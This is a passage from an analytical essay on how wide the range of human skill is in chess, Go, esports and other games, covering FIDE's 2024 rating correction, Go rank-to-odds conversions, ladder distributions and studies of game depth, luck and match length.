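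Sonas blames the way FIDE calculated first ratings. From 2010 to 2013, 46% of first ratings were between 1600 and 1899. Newcomers who started very low tended to gain points in their next 15 games and those who started very high tended to lose them, so the errors roughly cancelled out. After 2015, most new players were weak or young, and the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199. Newcomers in that range gained the most points afterwards, and those points came from established players. Sonas calls this a "deflation engine". The pandemic made it worse, because children kept improving online while FIDE rated almost no games, but Sonas had noticed the problem more than a decade ago.

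Deflation reached the best players last, since they mostly play each other. Against opponents rated at least 412 points lower, players rated 2400 to 2799 scored over 95% in 2010 and 2011, but 92.1% in 2022 and 2023. The pool of players below 1800 grew enormously after 2010, and some of those newcomers must have reached master strength, yet the number of players rated 2200 or above stayed flat and then began to shrink. This also suggests deflation. In the notes, Regan counts 31 players above 2700, down from more than 50 before the pandemic.

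A group of players rated near 1000 will contain some children who already play like 1400s, and they raise the group's results. So the 60% figure reflects outdated ratings as well as a stretched scale. Both made the list exaggerate the differences between groups, but these findings don't show that every pair of players was closer in skill than their ratings implied.

### The correction of March 2024

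FIDE adopted most of Sonas's proposals. On 1 March 2024 it gave every player below 2000 a one-time bonus:

new rating = old rating + 0.4 × (2000 − old rating)

A player rated 1000 moved to 1400, one rated 1500 to 1700, and one rated 1900 to 1940. Players above 2000 kept their ratings. The formula compressed the 1,000 points between 1000 and 2000 into 600, which matches the 60% Sonas had measured. Players below 2000 made up about 85% of the list, according to FIDE, and more than 300,000 people gained points.

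The other changes aimed to stop the ratings from stretching again. The higher minimum keeps newcomers out of the range that the bonus had just emptied. FIDE also began adding two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 to each newcomer's first results, which pulls extreme first ratings towards the middle. It also restored the 400-point cap on rating gaps for every game, after two years in which a player could benefit from it only once per tournament.

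Sonas expected the changes to fix only part of the problem. In a simulation that applied them from January 2022, they removed about two thirds of the difference between predicted and actual scores. A half-size bonus, which would raise a 1000 rating to 1200, removed only a third. Some of the error remained because the changes did not adjust ratings above 2000, which had also spread out a little.

Otto Milvang, quoted by Chess.com in *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*, objected that FIDE's plan to add rating points had no mechanism to prevent new deflation. Milvang's model also showed a large difference between German and Indian players, and Milvang said it was impossible to tell whether the difference was real. Adding points by the same formula in both countries can't show whether it is.

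Regan tested the correction without using game results. Stronger players choose a chess engine's top move more often, and Regan thinks this rate should rise in a straight line with rating if the ratings are sound. The graph was curved before the correction, but in games from July to December 2024 it was straight, and Regan called the fit "letter-perfect". A second measure, the average amount by which a player's moves fall short of the engine's, was still curved below 1800. Regan suspects the scaling of that measure may be at fault.

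vladchess found that the average rating on FIDE's list fell by about one point a month from March 2024 to June 2025. The ratings at fixed percentiles fell too, even for the top 1%, and players piled up at the new minimum of 1400. vladchess takes this as proof that deflation continues. But about 3,500 new players were joining every month, and if most of them are weak, the average and every percentile will fall even when every rating is right. Comparing predicted and actual scores, as Sonas did, could show which explanation is correct, because weak newcomers with correct ratings would not make favourites score less than predicted.

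US Chess makes smaller corrections regularly. Each year its ratings committee checks the ratings of established, active players aged 35 to 45, whose true strength should change little, and tries to keep them near the level of late 1997. Beginning in 2023, the federation added points to the pool by making it easier, in two steps, for players to earn bonus points after an unusually good event. Glickman (2026), in *Ratings Committee Report*, finds that ratings have rebounded modestly since the year before but are still below the target. Glickman also sees players clustering at what look like minimum ratings, and possibly a widening gap between the top and bottom of the pool, so the American scale may be stretching as well.

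The FIDE correction narrowed the range of ratings by 400 points, or two class steps, without changing anyone's skill. A median player, rated 1715 today, would have had about 1525 on the old scale, close to the rule-of-thumb average of 1500 that AI Impacts used. That player is about 1,280 points below a champion rated 2804 on the old scale and about 1,090 below on the new one.

For beginners the change could be larger. Regan's chain has five class steps between 1000 and 2000, but by Sonas's measurements they were worth only three. If the stretching continued at the same rate below 1000, where FIDE has no results, an adult beginner's rating would be corrected from 600 to 1160, and the distance to Carlsen would be about eight class steps instead of eleven. The range that AI Impacts used to time the progress of chess programs, from 800 to 2882, would shrink from 2,082 points to about 1,600.

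## How wide is the range in Go and in esports?

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board to surround territory, and a weaker player can start with extra stones, called handicap stones. The number of handicap stones that makes the game even directly measures the gap in strength, and players used this measure long before anyone calculated a rating. Skill can also be measured in winning odds, and the median player's place in the human range depends heavily on the choice of measure.

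### Ranks and stones

A Go player who has just learned the rules is usually about 30 kyu. Kyu numbers fall as a player improves, down to 1 kyu. The next rank is 1 dan, and dan numbers then rise to 7. According to the Irish Go Association's *Ranking System*, professionals have separate grades, from 1 to 9 dan, which they can earn only through national professional systems such as those of Japan, Korea and China.

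Amateur ranks are about one stone apart. In an even game Black moves first and White gets about seven points, called komi, in return. If the players are one rank apart, the weaker one takes Black and White gives up the komi. If they are three ranks apart, Black puts three stones on the board before White's first move. That handicap is worth only about two and a half ranks, because Black would have had the first stone anyway and the komi White gives up is worth about half a stone. The European rating system treats a handicap of H stones as adding 100 × (H − 0.5) points to the weaker player's rating. Dave de Vos explains this rule in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*.

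Professional grades are only 30 points apart on the European scale, while amateur ranks are 100 points apart. The scale places a new professional level with a 7-dan amateur, and a 9-dan professional only 2.4 stones higher. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) defines the human range as 30 kyu to at least 9-dan professional, which is about 38 stones on the European scale.

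### What a stone is worth in odds

The European Go Federation gives an average 1 dan 2100 points and puts its floor at −900, or 30 kyu. The European Go Database's *EGF Official ratings system* sets out the formula in use since 2021. The expected score of a player rated r1 against one rated r2 is

E = 1 / (1 + e^(β(r2) − β(r1))), where β(r) = −7 ln(3300 − r)

Turning this into odds gives a simpler expression:

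E / (1 − E) = ((3300 − r2) / (3300 − r1))^7

The odds here depend on the ratio of the players' distances from 3300, rather than on the difference between their ratings as in chess, so a 100-point lead gives the stronger player better odds near the top. A 1 dan, 1,200 points short of 3300, is a 1.75 to 1 favourite over a 1 kyu, who is 1,300 short. A 7 dan, 600 points short, is a 2.9 to 1 favourite over a 6 dan, who is 700 short.

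The last column below converts these odds into Elo-type points, meaning the rating lead that would produce the same odds in the chess formula.

| One-rank step | Stronger player's expected score | Elo-type points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu to 19 kyu | 0.56 | 39 |
| 10 kyu to 9 kyu | 0.58 | 57 |
| 1 kyu to 1 dan | 0.64 | 97 |
| 6 dan to 7 dan | 0.75 | 187 |

Real results look similar. De Vos analysed about a million European tournament games from 1996 to 2019 and reported in *ELO width of Tygem ranks* (2020) that a player one rank ahead won 57% of the time at 13 kyu, 64% at 1 dan and 76% at 7 dan. The usual explanation is that strong players are better at keeping a small lead. Each player makes well over a hundred moves in a game, which gives weak players many chances to lose one.

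After a tournament, a player's rating r changes by con × (S − E) for each game, plus a bonus. The factor con, which corresponds to k in Elo's rule, equals ((3300 − r)/200)^1.6. That comes to 84 for a 20 kyu, 18 for a 1 dan and 6 for a 7 dan. The bonus is added because players tend to improve, and it shrinks from about 8 points a game at 30 kyu to about 1 at 3 kyu. A 1 dan who beats a 2 dan gains 11.4 points plus a bonus of 0.5.

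The bonus was too small before 2021, so ratings deflated. The European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* page gives the example of a player rated 2 dan in 2000 who would have slipped to 1 dan by 2020 without getting weaker. When the federation recalculated ratings from every result since 1996 with the new formula, one 1-kyu player rose from 1992 points to 2068 and became a 1 dan. Some weaker players gained up to 140 points.

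The old formula also overrated favourites. It gave a 1 kyu about a 28% chance against a 1 dan, but 1 kyu players won about 39% of such games in de Vos's data. De Vos writes in *Revised European go ratings* that Aleš Cieplý, who designed the original system, found the same problem in about 2001 and suggested a curve based on 7/(3300 − r). The federation adopted that curve two decades later.

Sonas found much the same fault in chess, but FIDE fixed it by moving players' ratings closer together. The Go federation kept its ranks 100 points apart and lowered the stronger player's predicted odds of winning. The old formula implied a gap of about 3,600 Elo-type points between 20 kyu and 7 dan, and the new one implies about 2,000.

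That smaller figure may be too low. Cieplý blamed the mismatch on the McMahon system, which most European tournaments use. It gives higher-ranked players a head start in points and then pairs people whose totals are close. A 3 dan will tend to meet a 1 dan when the 3 dan is having a bad tournament and the 1 dan a good one, so the results understate the usual gap between them. Rating errors have a similar effect. Labelle (2021), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, points out that if some listed 5 kyus are really 7 kyus and others 3 kyus, observed win rates will be closer to even than if every rank were right.

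### Where the median Go player stands

The median of the European list is hard to interpret because its scale used to stop at 20 kyu. A participant in *Comparison of go rank with chess rating* found about 5,500 players, 14% of the list, with exactly the minimum rating of 100. The participant first deleted them, thinking they had probably never played a game, but others replied that they were real players whose results would have put them at or below the floor. The floor is now 30 kyu, but the database keeps the old ranks because correcting them in hindsight is "technically kind of impossible", according to the European Go Database's *The official database of Go tournaments in Europe*.

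The list also depends on who enters tournaments, and many of its tens of thousands of players have played very little. Boclé (2025) reports in *EGD Insights* that about half of tournament players in the United Kingdom enter only one event a year. Many recent British newcomers already had dan ranks at their first tournament, while many Romanian newcomers start at 20 kyu or below. A median across both countries would reflect recruitment as much as skill.

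Go servers give cleaner figures. On the Online Go Server (OGS), the median rank was 8.2 kyu, according to *Unofficial OGS rank histogram 2021* (2021). A quarter of players were 13.4 kyu or weaker, a tenth were at most one stone weaker than 1 dan, and the top 1% began at 4.9 dan. On KGS, an older server, the median was 5 kyu in 2010. *Go Playing Population by Rating* (nazgand, 2015) used a KGS list of 31,063 players, of whom about a quarter were 9 kyu or weaker and about 1% were above 5 dan. The two servers nearly agree about the top 1%, but differ by three or four stones at the median and at the cutoff for the weakest quarter.

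Part of that difference may come from the ranks themselves. *Quantifying OGS's rank deflation over time* describes a test in which a neural network guessed players' KGS ranks from their moves. Before OGS corrected its ranks in 2021, the network's guesses for many weaker OGS players were far stronger than their listed ranks. The two scales roughly matched from 2021 to 2024, and then OGS ranks below 10 kyu began to drift again. The median also depends on whether accounts or games in progress are counted. *Ranks histogram of ongoing live OGS games 2024* (2024) counted the people playing live at fifteen moments in July 2024 and found that 4 kyu was the most common rank, with 7.7% of players, though this may only mean that 4 kyu players play more often.

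People who play on a server are stronger than people who only know the rules. nazgand, a 9 kyu, multiplied the KGS shares by a count of 24 million Go players worldwide and concluded that 17.8 million people were better. Herman Hiddema, a Dutch 4 dan, replied that the count probably included anyone who had ever had the game explained to them. The count listed 40,000 players in Germany, where only 5,700 people had entered a rated event in twenty years, though for Romania it listed 2,000, fewer than the 2,700 who had entered one. Hiddema thought it possible that most of the 24 million were weaker than 25 kyu.

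### From a beginner to the best professional

South Korea's Shin Jin-seo has ranked first in Korea since January 2020. Labelle puts ordinary 9-dan professionals at 9.4 dan on the amateur scale and thinks the best might be close to 10 dan, or 3000 European points. The table uses 3000 points for the top of the range and the federation's formula for the odds. It also treats server ranks as European ranks, which could be wrong by a stone or two.

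| Level | European points | Stones below the top | Elo-type points below the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 3000 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-dan professional | 2940 | 0.6 | 220 |
| 7-dan amateur or new professional | 2700 | 3 | 840 |
| 1 dan | 2100 | 9 | 1,690 |
| KGS median, 5 kyu | 1600 | 14 | 2,110 |
| OGS median, 8 kyu | 1300 | 17 | 2,310 |
| 20 kyu | 100 | 29 | 2,880 |
| Beginner, 30 kyu | −900 | 39 | 3,210 |

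The median OGS player is 22 stones above a beginner and 17 below the best professional. In Elo-type points, the same player is only 900 above a beginner and 2,300 below the best professional. The two scales differ most near the top. The 12 stones from the OGS median to 5 dan, roughly the 99th percentile, are worth about 1,100 Elo-type points, while the five stones from 5 dan to the best professional are worth about 1,200. If Hiddema was right that the median person who knows the rules is about 25 kyu, that person is 34 stones below the best professional and only 150 Elo-type points above a beginner.

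Ilya Shikshin, the highest-rated European professional in 2026, was also some way below the top, with 2830 points according to the European Go Federation. By the formula, he would win about one game in 24 against a player rated 3000.

The Elo-type column is less certain than the stones. Labelle collected estimates of what one stone is worth and found very different values:

- about 50 points on IGS, another Go server, whose median player is about 4 kyu
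- 148 points for players between 30 and 5 kyu, and 226 for those at 2 dan or stronger, in the rating formula that KGS uses
- about 270 points at every level in the American Go Association's formula
- about 300 points among professionals, from a bold extrapolation based on how changes in komi affect results

The IGS value, applied to all 39 stones, gives a human range of about 2,000 points. The KGS figures give about 6,600, and the American constant gives more than 10,000. Game results rule out the American constant for weak players. It predicts that a player with a one-stone lead wins more than 80% of games, but at 13 kyu such players won 57%, and rating errors are too small to explain the difference. The KGS figures are harder to rule out, because KGS has its own pool of players and nobody knows how much rating errors flatten the European results. Labelle also found that European win rates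 behave strangely below about 12 kyu, and suspected that the old 20-kyu floor was the cause.

At the top, the formula is sensitive to the champion's exact rating. Raising the best professional by half a stone, to 3050, adds 220 Elo-type points to the range. The odds of winning grow without limit as a rating approaches 3300, which corresponds to 13 dan. Labelle cites estimates that put perfect play at the same level, about three stones above the best professionals.

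Professional ratings offer a rough check on the table, which puts 840 points between a new professional and the best. The site Go Ratings rates professionals on its own Elo-type scale. China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, stood at about 3675 on that scale in July 2017, according to the forum thread *Shin Jinseo*. Go Ratings' *Kim Junghyun* shows a professional rated about 3457 in 2024 whose opponents that year ranged from 3068 to 3633. Ke's rating is about 610 points above the weakest of them, so the two gaps are at least of the same order of magnitude.

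### Four online ladders

Online games have far more players than Go tournaments, but the companies that run them mostly publish ranks, which are much less informative than ratings.

StarCraft II is the esport closest to chess, because it is a one-on-one strategy game. In 2016 its publisher, Blizzard, redesigned the ladder to put 4% of players in Bronze, 23% in each of Silver, Gold, Platinum and Diamond, and 4% in Master. Above them is Grandmaster, for the top 200 players in each region. These shares put the median player on the border between Gold and Platinum, however wide the range of skill is. Only the matchmaking rating (MMR) behind the leagues can show how far a Grandmaster is from the median.

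Dota 2, a game between teams of five, has medals that run from Herald to Immortal, most of them divided into five stars. Esports Tales' *Dota 2 Rank distribution and Medals in February 2025* (2025), a fan site's page that has since been updated, put Crusader 1 at the 36th percentile in December 2025, Legend 1 at the 73rd and Divine 1 at the 92nd. The median falls near the border between Crusader and Archon. Medals correspond to matchmaking rating (MMR), with about 154 points to a star in this part of the ladder, which puts the median player at roughly 2,200. The best players have passed 10,000, nearly 8,000 points higher. A Dota point must represent a much smaller advantage than a chess point, because if 400 MMR meant odds of 10 to 1, as 400 points do in chess, the best player would be an implausible favourite over the median player, by about 10^20 to 1. The ladder alone is not enough to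 work out how much smaller.

For League of Legends, also a game between teams of five, Riot Games lets outside sites collect ranks through a data feed. Esports Tales' *League of Legends Rank Distribution in February 2025* (2025) compared several of these sites and found that their figures barely differed. In August 2026 Gold was the largest tier and contained the median player, according to the fan site NerfPlz (2026). Professionals play several tiers higher, in Challenger, which holds only the top few hundred players in a region. Because Riot hides MMR, the ladder shows that professionals rank above Gold players but not by how many points.

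Valorant is a shooter for two teams of five, also from Riot. The tracking site valking.gg's *Ranked Distribution* (2026) gives these shares for May 2026:

| Tier | Division I | Division II | Division III | Players in this tier or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| Bronze | 5.4% | 5.5% | 4.4% | 21.8% |
| Silver | 7.3% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 41.7% |
| Gold | 9.1% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 64.3% |
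| Platinum | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.4% | 82.7% |

The median player is at the very top of Gold I, and 17% of players are in Diamond or above. These figures leave out Radiant, the tier for the top 500 players in each region, where one would look for the professionals. They therefore miss the part of the distribution that matters most for the human range.

### What the publishers' rules do to the numbers

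The share of Valorant players falls within each tier from Silver up, then jumps at the start of the next tier. It rises from 4.4% in Bronze III to 7.3% in Silver I, and from 5.9% in Silver III to 9.1% in Gold I. Skill alone would hardly produce this pattern, because players' abilities should not bunch up just above the lines Riot drew. People may stop playing once they reach a new tier, or the game may make it hard to fall back out of one. Either way, some players are in Gold I because of the boundary.

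Publishers also move the boundaries between ranks. NerfPlz reports a common complaint that League of Legends ranks have become easier to reach, and agrees that the boundaries have moved. In 2023, Riot added a tier, Emerald, between Platinum and Diamond. Reaching Platinum before that change was a different achievement from reaching it afterwards, so a chart of tiers over several years cannot show whether players improved.

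Resets make it harder to compare ratings from different dates. League of Legends' displayed ranks drop when a season starts, so players look weaker in a chart from the first weeks than in one from the end. Dota 2 has recalculated the MMR itself. Esports Tales dates the last two mass recalibrations to late 2020, when every player could reset, and April 2023, when resetting was mandatory and the game switched to Glicko. Comparing a Dota 2 rating from 2022 with one from 2024 is a little like comparing chess ratings from before and after FIDE's correction.

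Some Go ranks come from promotion rules, with no published rating underneath. *Fox Go Server rank calculator* (2025) explains that the Chinese server Fox works as a set of leagues. A 3 dan plays other 3 dans and moves up or down based on recent results. On Tygem, a Korean server, a 5 dan must win 15 of the last 20 games to reach 6 dan. Such rules affect how wide a range of skill each rank covers. If Tygem required only 12 wins, players would rise sooner and the top ranks would fill up. Tygem also lets newcomers choose their own rank, up to 3 dan, and a 2018 survey suggests that its 4 dan is roughly a European 1 dan.

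To get odds from a team game's MMR, one also has to know how the company credits a team's result to its members. Suppose one player has a 400-point advantage, which would give an expected score of 0.91 one against one, and the other nine players in the match are equal. If a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, as TrueSkill assumes, the result includes the random variation of ten players instead of two. This makes the random part √5 times as large, so the 400 points count for about 180 and the expected score falls to 0.74. If the system instead averages the five ratings on each side, the 400-point advantage becomes 80 points and the expected score is 0.61.

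Matchmaking also obscures the odds between players far apart in skill. These games try to pair players of equal strength, so a settled Gold player and a settled professional may both win about half their games. The median player is then linked to the top only through a chain of small steps, and small errors add up. If a player 100 points ahead is expected to win 64% of the time but really wins 62%, the true gap is 85 points. Over twenty such steps, 2,000 points would shrink to 1,700.

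Ladder data also include second accounts, which players call smurfs. NerfPlz notes that they sit in low tiers while their owners are much better. Ladder charts count them as extra people, usually near the bottom. A reopened account can be underrated in the same way. A 1-dan player on the European scale returned to a Tygem account after a break and won 77% of 13 games at 1 kyu, then 70% of 63 games at 1, 2 and 3 dan, before reaching 4 dan. During those 76 games the player was stronger than the listed rank, which made everyone who lost to the account look a little weaker than they were.

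This makes tiers in different games hard to compare. For example, climbing two tiers from Crusader 1 to Legend 1 in Dota 2 takes a player from the 36th percentile to the 73rd, and climbing two tiers from Gold I to Diamond I in Valorant takes a player from the 51st to the 88th. Each climb passes about 37% of players. If skill follows a bell curve in both games, the Dota climb covers 0.95 standard deviations and the Valorant climb 1.16. If the standard deviation is also 300 Elo points in each game, a player at the top of the climb would have an expected score against one at the bottom of 0.84 in Dota 2 and 0.88 in Valorant. But if the standard deviation in Dota 2 were 500, the Dota figure would be 0.94, higher than Valorant's. The percentiles would be the same in both cases, so the right standard deviation can't be worked out from the ladders.

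## Can the widths of different games be compared?

The spread of Elo ratings in a game depends not only on the range of human skill but also on who plays, how the ratings are computed and how long a match lasts. Match length alone can change the spread by a factor of ten. A 200-point lead means an expected score of 0.76 in any game with Elo ratings, but if Go players were spread over twice as many points as chess players, that would not show that Go has twice the human range.

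### One rating method for twelve games

The most careful attempt at a comparison is *Measuring skill and chance in games* (2020), by the economists Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler. To get a number for each game, they computed new ratings from raw results, in the same way for every game, instead of using the ratings that federations publish. They were interested in a legal question, whether a game depends mostly on chance, because many countries regulate such games. Courts have disagreed about poker. German courts treat it as a game of chance and the card game skat as a game of skill, a distinction that goes back to a 1906 decision, according to Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020).

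Every player starts at 0. The matches then go through the ordinary Elo update in order of date, with one value of k for everybody in that game. The economists chose the k that predicted the results best, which means the k that makes this quantity as small as possible:

L(k) = (1/T) × the sum of (S − E)² over both players in every match

Here T is the number of matches, and S and E are the actual and expected scores from the update rule. E depends on k because the ratings do. If k is 0, ratings never change, every prediction is 0.5, and L is 0.5 in a game without draws. The best k for Go was 104, which lowered L to 0.384. The best k for two-player poker was 4.9, which lowered L only to 0.494. Players' past results therefore help a great deal in predicting the next game in Go but very little in poker.

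The measure of width is the standard deviation of the final ratings among "regulars", the players with at least 25 matches. For a game of pure chance it should be zero, since past results would not help predict future ones and the best k would be close to 0. The economists checked this by replacing every result in three of their datasets with a coin flip, and the standard deviation among regulars was below 0.6 each time.

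The chess data come from slow games played from 2000 to 2016, and the Go data come from games without handicap on the Online Go Server. The tennis data cover men's professional matches from 1968 to 2017. The backgammon, skat and Tetris results come from a European site where people play for money. Each poker match is a tournament with a $3.50 entry fee, in which two people start with equal stacks of chips and play until one has them all.

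| Game | Matches | Regulars | Standard deviation | Expected score of a player one standard deviation better | Expected score of the 99th percentile against the 1st |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 222,334 | 3,165 | 278.9 | 83.3% | 99.9% |
| Tennis | 614,714 | 6,502 | 218.8 | 77.9% | 99.7% |
| Chess | 4,253,630 | 71,345 | 171.7 | 72.9% | 99.3% |
| Tetris (two players) | 47,507 | 882 | 95.7 | 63.4% | 94.4% |
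| Skat | 28,262 | 793 | 29.4 | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| Backgammon | 42,126 | 780 | 24.8 | 53.6% | 68.6% |
| Poker (two players) | 191,704 | 1,883 | 22.9 | 53.3% | 66.9% |

By this measure, the range of skill in Go is 1.6 times as wide as in chess, and the range in chess is 7.5 times as wide as in poker. The order of the games hardly changes if one instead counts all players, or only those with at least 100 matches, but the ratios do. The range in chess is 20 times as wide as in poker among all players, and 6 times as wide among those with at least 100 matches.

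This probably has to do with the small k. A win against an equal opponent in poker is worth about 2.5 points, so someone who won their first 25 tournaments against average players would have gained less than 60. In chess, where the best k was 57, a single win is worth 28. A poker player's rating therefore stays near its starting value for a long time, however good the player is, and the true spread of poker skill is likely to be wider than 22.9. *Adapting Skill Ratings to Luck-Based Hidden-Information Games* (December 2025) makes a related criticism, that standard rating systems infer skill less accurately when chance has a large effect on results.

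### Chess with coin flips

Duersch and colleagues built a benchmark for deciding whether a game is mostly chance. They replaced a randomly chosen half of their chess results with random ones, keeping the share of draws the same, and called this "50%-chess". Its standard deviation was 44.9. Tetris has a higher standard deviation and skat, backgammon and poker have lower ones, so the economists classify the last three as games that depend mostly on chance. They had to replace about three quarters of the chess results to match poker.

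They also simulated a stricter benchmark, in which half of the matches always go to the better player and a coin toss decides the rest. Its standard deviation was 122.8. Chess, tennis and Go pass this test too, but Tetris doesn't.

Replacing half the chess results with coin flips cut the spread of ratings by almost three quarters, from 171.7 to 44.9. The coin flips alone should only roughly halve it. A player with a 172-point lead has an expected score of 0.73, which falls to 0.61 if a coin decides half the games, and 0.61 corresponds to a lead of 81 points. The rest of the drop is probably the small-k effect again, since the best k for 50%-chess was 12. Comparing poker with 50%-chess is fairer than comparing it with ordinary chess, because the method narrows the spread of ratings in both poker and 50%-chess.

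The Elo formula also doesn't fit 50%-chess. No one can have an expected score above 0.75 in it, because even a perfect player averages only half the points from the random games. Yet the fitted ratings give a player at the 99th percentile an expected score of 0.79 against one at the 1st. When the economists used a formula that accounts for the coin flips, the figure fell to 0.72 and their main conclusions didn't change.

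### Counting steps

Long before anyone had millions of results, people compared games by their depth, which László Mérő measured as the number of class steps from beginner to champion. *The New Chess World Champion* (Regan, 2014) gives Mérő's figures, partly from memory of a discussion in the 1990s. The backgammon champion William Robertie had the same idea and called the count a game's complexity number. His table appears in *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (The Gammon Press, 2014). *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud et al., 2015) gives a third set of figures, most of them lower bounds.

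| Game | Mérő, as Regan recalls | Robertie | Cauwet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 25 | 40 | at least 40 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 14 | | at least 11 |
| Chess | 11 | 14 | at least 16 |
| Draughts (checkers) | 10 | 8 | at least 8 |
| Backgammon | 10 | 8 | at least 4 |
| Poker | | 8 | at least 1 |

Go ranks first in every column, but little else is consistent across them. Some of the differences arise because the counts start at different skill levels. Mérő's chess count starts from an adult beginner rated 600, while Robertie's starts from a complete beginner rated about zero, and the extra 600 points account for Robertie's three extra steps.

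The number of steps in a game also depends on the size of the step. Cauwet and colleagues define a game's depth as the largest number of players who can be lined up so that each beats the next at least 60% of the time. A 60% step is 70 Elo points wide and a 75% step is 191, so the same game has 2.7 times as many 60% steps as 75% steps. Chess from 600 to 2800 has about 31 steps of 60%, almost twice the 16 in the table.

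The 2015 figures seem to mix the two step sizes. For Go on the small 9×9 board, the paper reports a range of 2,200 points between a program that moves at random and the best program, and concludes that the depth is 14, but its own definition gives about 32. For full-sized Go, the paper did convert to the smaller steps. Its estimate started from 13 classes between 20 kyu and 9 dan, with the stronger player winning 75% of games between neighbouring classes. Multiplying by 2.7 gave 35, which was raised to 40 after looking at other ratings. Robertie's 40 counts the larger steps, so the two entries of 40 for Go describe ranges that differ by a factor of almost three. The 3,210 Elo-type points between a beginner and the best professional, calculated from the European formula in the previous section, would make 16 class steps or about 45 steps of 60%.

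### Why depth explodes when anyone may play

Cauwet and colleagues also prove that depth has no sensible value unless one restricts which players the chain can include. They do this by building an enormous chain entirely from terrible players.

Go players could form a long chain in which each one always beats the next, even if none of them knew how to surround territory. Each player would have a different number and open the game by writing it on the board in binary. Players would record one digit with each stone by placing it on one of two agreed points, with Black using the top of the board and White the bottom. Once both numbers were on the board, the player with the larger number would resign. Player 1 would then always beat player 2, player 2 would always beat player 3, and so on. Ten stones each are enough for 1,024 players, and twenty are enough for more than a million.

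With b binary digits the chain has 2^b players, so the depth grows exponentially with the amount of information that players can exchange. Nearly every game allows some exchange and is therefore absurdly deep. The players in this proof are contrived, but the result also matters for real rating lists. The lower end of a human range contains many ways of playing badly, some of which reliably beat others. Counting down to young children or random movers can therefore add many steps that have little to do with what makes the game hard.

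A game can have a large depth without requiring skill. Cauwet and colleagues give the example of a contest in which the person with the larger bank account number wins. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* suggests a game in which the taller person wins. With accurate enough instruments, that game has about seven billion levels.

Even among sensible players, a game's measured range depends on which ones are included. The 2015 paper compared ordinary 9×9 Go with Killall-Go, a variant in which Black gets a large handicap and White wins by keeping a single stone alive. The players were versions of one program that did different amounts of calculation per move. With 15 versions, the range was 1,690 points in Killall-Go and 349 in ordinary Go. Much of the difference came from a few large jumps, where one version very easily beat the version just below it.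 With only two versions, the two games had nearly the same range.

They also found that adding up the steps in a chain gives a different result from matching the strongest player directly against the weakest. In a true Elo system the two results would be equal. This is the same weakness at large gaps that Sonas measured in FIDE's ratings, and it affects every depth calculated by adding small steps.

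### Comparing typical players

Jerdee and Newman (2023) point out in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* that the distance from the best player to the worst tends to grow as more people join the pool, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. They instead count the levels between two typical players, where a level is a skill gap at which the better player wins 73% of the time.

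Their model also separates luck from depth. The chance that one player beats another is

p = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−βs))

where s is the difference between the two players' scores, scaled so that a typical pair is 1 apart. The number β is the depth, in levels, and α is the share of games that a coin flip decides. An α of 0.5 gives the same mixture as 50%-chess.

| Competition | Levels between two typical players |
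|---|---|
| Scrabble tournaments | 0.68 |
| NBA basketball | 1.01 |
| Online chess | 1.17 |
| Men's professional tennis | 1.44 |
| Men's international football | 1.73 |
| Super Smash Bros. Melee tournaments | 1.77 |

Jerdee and Newman call β the "depth of competition" and do not conclude that football is a deeper game than chess, since a tournament limited to masters would have a small β even though chess has many levels. Their chess players had all played at least 200 games on Lichess, and even the best and worst of them were only 4.2 levels apart, far short of Mérő's 11. The NFL, an even more selective pool of 32 professional American football teams, spans about two class steps, according to the University at Buffalo notes.

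The two studies give similar results for tennis and chess, the two games they both cover. Jerdee and Newman find tennis 1.23 times as wide as chess, and Duersch and colleagues find it 1.27 times as wide. But the tennis pools contain only professionals, while the chess pools include many amateurs. If the tennis data included millions of club players, its spread would surely be much larger.

Luck proved hard to measure in games. If the better player wins 55% of the time, the two players may be close in skill, or they may be far apart in a game that chance often decides. These cases can't be distinguished from results between evenly matched players, and for all six competitions in the table the data were compatible with no luck at all. The distinction matters more when the gaps between competitors are larger. For dominance contests among captive mice, a model without luck gave a depth of 2.1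 levels, while a model with luck gave 26.5, with about a quarter of the contests decided at random. Older counts of depth, which ignore luck, could be wrong by a similar factor in a game like backgammon.

### How match length changes the width

If Anna has a 60% chance of winning each game against Ben and they never draw, she leads him by 70 Elo points. If they play best-of-three matches and the rating system counts only who wins each match, she wins 64.8% of the time and leads by 106 points. In best-of-nine matches, she wins 73.3% of the time and leads by 176 points. Their skill is the same in each case, but the rating gap is two and a half times as wide with best-of-nine matches as with single games.

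For players who are close in skill, the rating gap grows roughly with the square root of the match length. *Beyond the Federer paradox in tennis* (2026) explains why. A single point decides a match only when the other points split evenly, and the chance of that is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of points. Any of the N points could be decisive, so the total effect of a small advantage on each point grows as N/√N, or √N. Tennis's grouping of points into games and sets changes this by only a few percent.

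Tennis matches are long in this sense. By the same paper's calculation, a man needs 52.5% of the points to win 80% of best-of-five-set tennis matches, but 54.6% to win as often in table tennis over five games. *Game, Set, Match* (2026) gets nearly the same result for tennis using separate rates for serving and receiving. A player who wins 60% of the points on his own serve and 45% on his opponent's, an average of 52.5%, has a 79.5% chance of winning over five sets.

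Winning 52.5% of points corresponds to an Elo lead of 17, and an 80% chance of winning the match corresponds to a lead of 241, so the length of the match multiplies the gap by 14. Most professional matches are best of three sets, where the factor is nearer 10. If tennis players were rated point by point, the standard deviation of 218.8 in the Heidelberg table would therefore shrink to about 20, which is no wider than the spread in backgammon or poker.

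Poker offers a direct test, because the same website runs long and short versions of the same tournament. Lambrecht (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker*, applied the best-fit Elo method to both. In regular tournaments of Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player starts with 1,500 chips. In "hyper-turbo" tournaments they start with 500, with the same compulsory bets, so a few hands often decide the result. The standard deviation of ratings was 22.9 in the regular tournaments and 5.4 in the hyper-turbo ones. In Omaha, a variant with four private cards per player instead of two, it fell from 28.6 to 6.7. Hyper-turbo players also have less time for each decision, and Lambrecht could not say how much of the drop comes from that.

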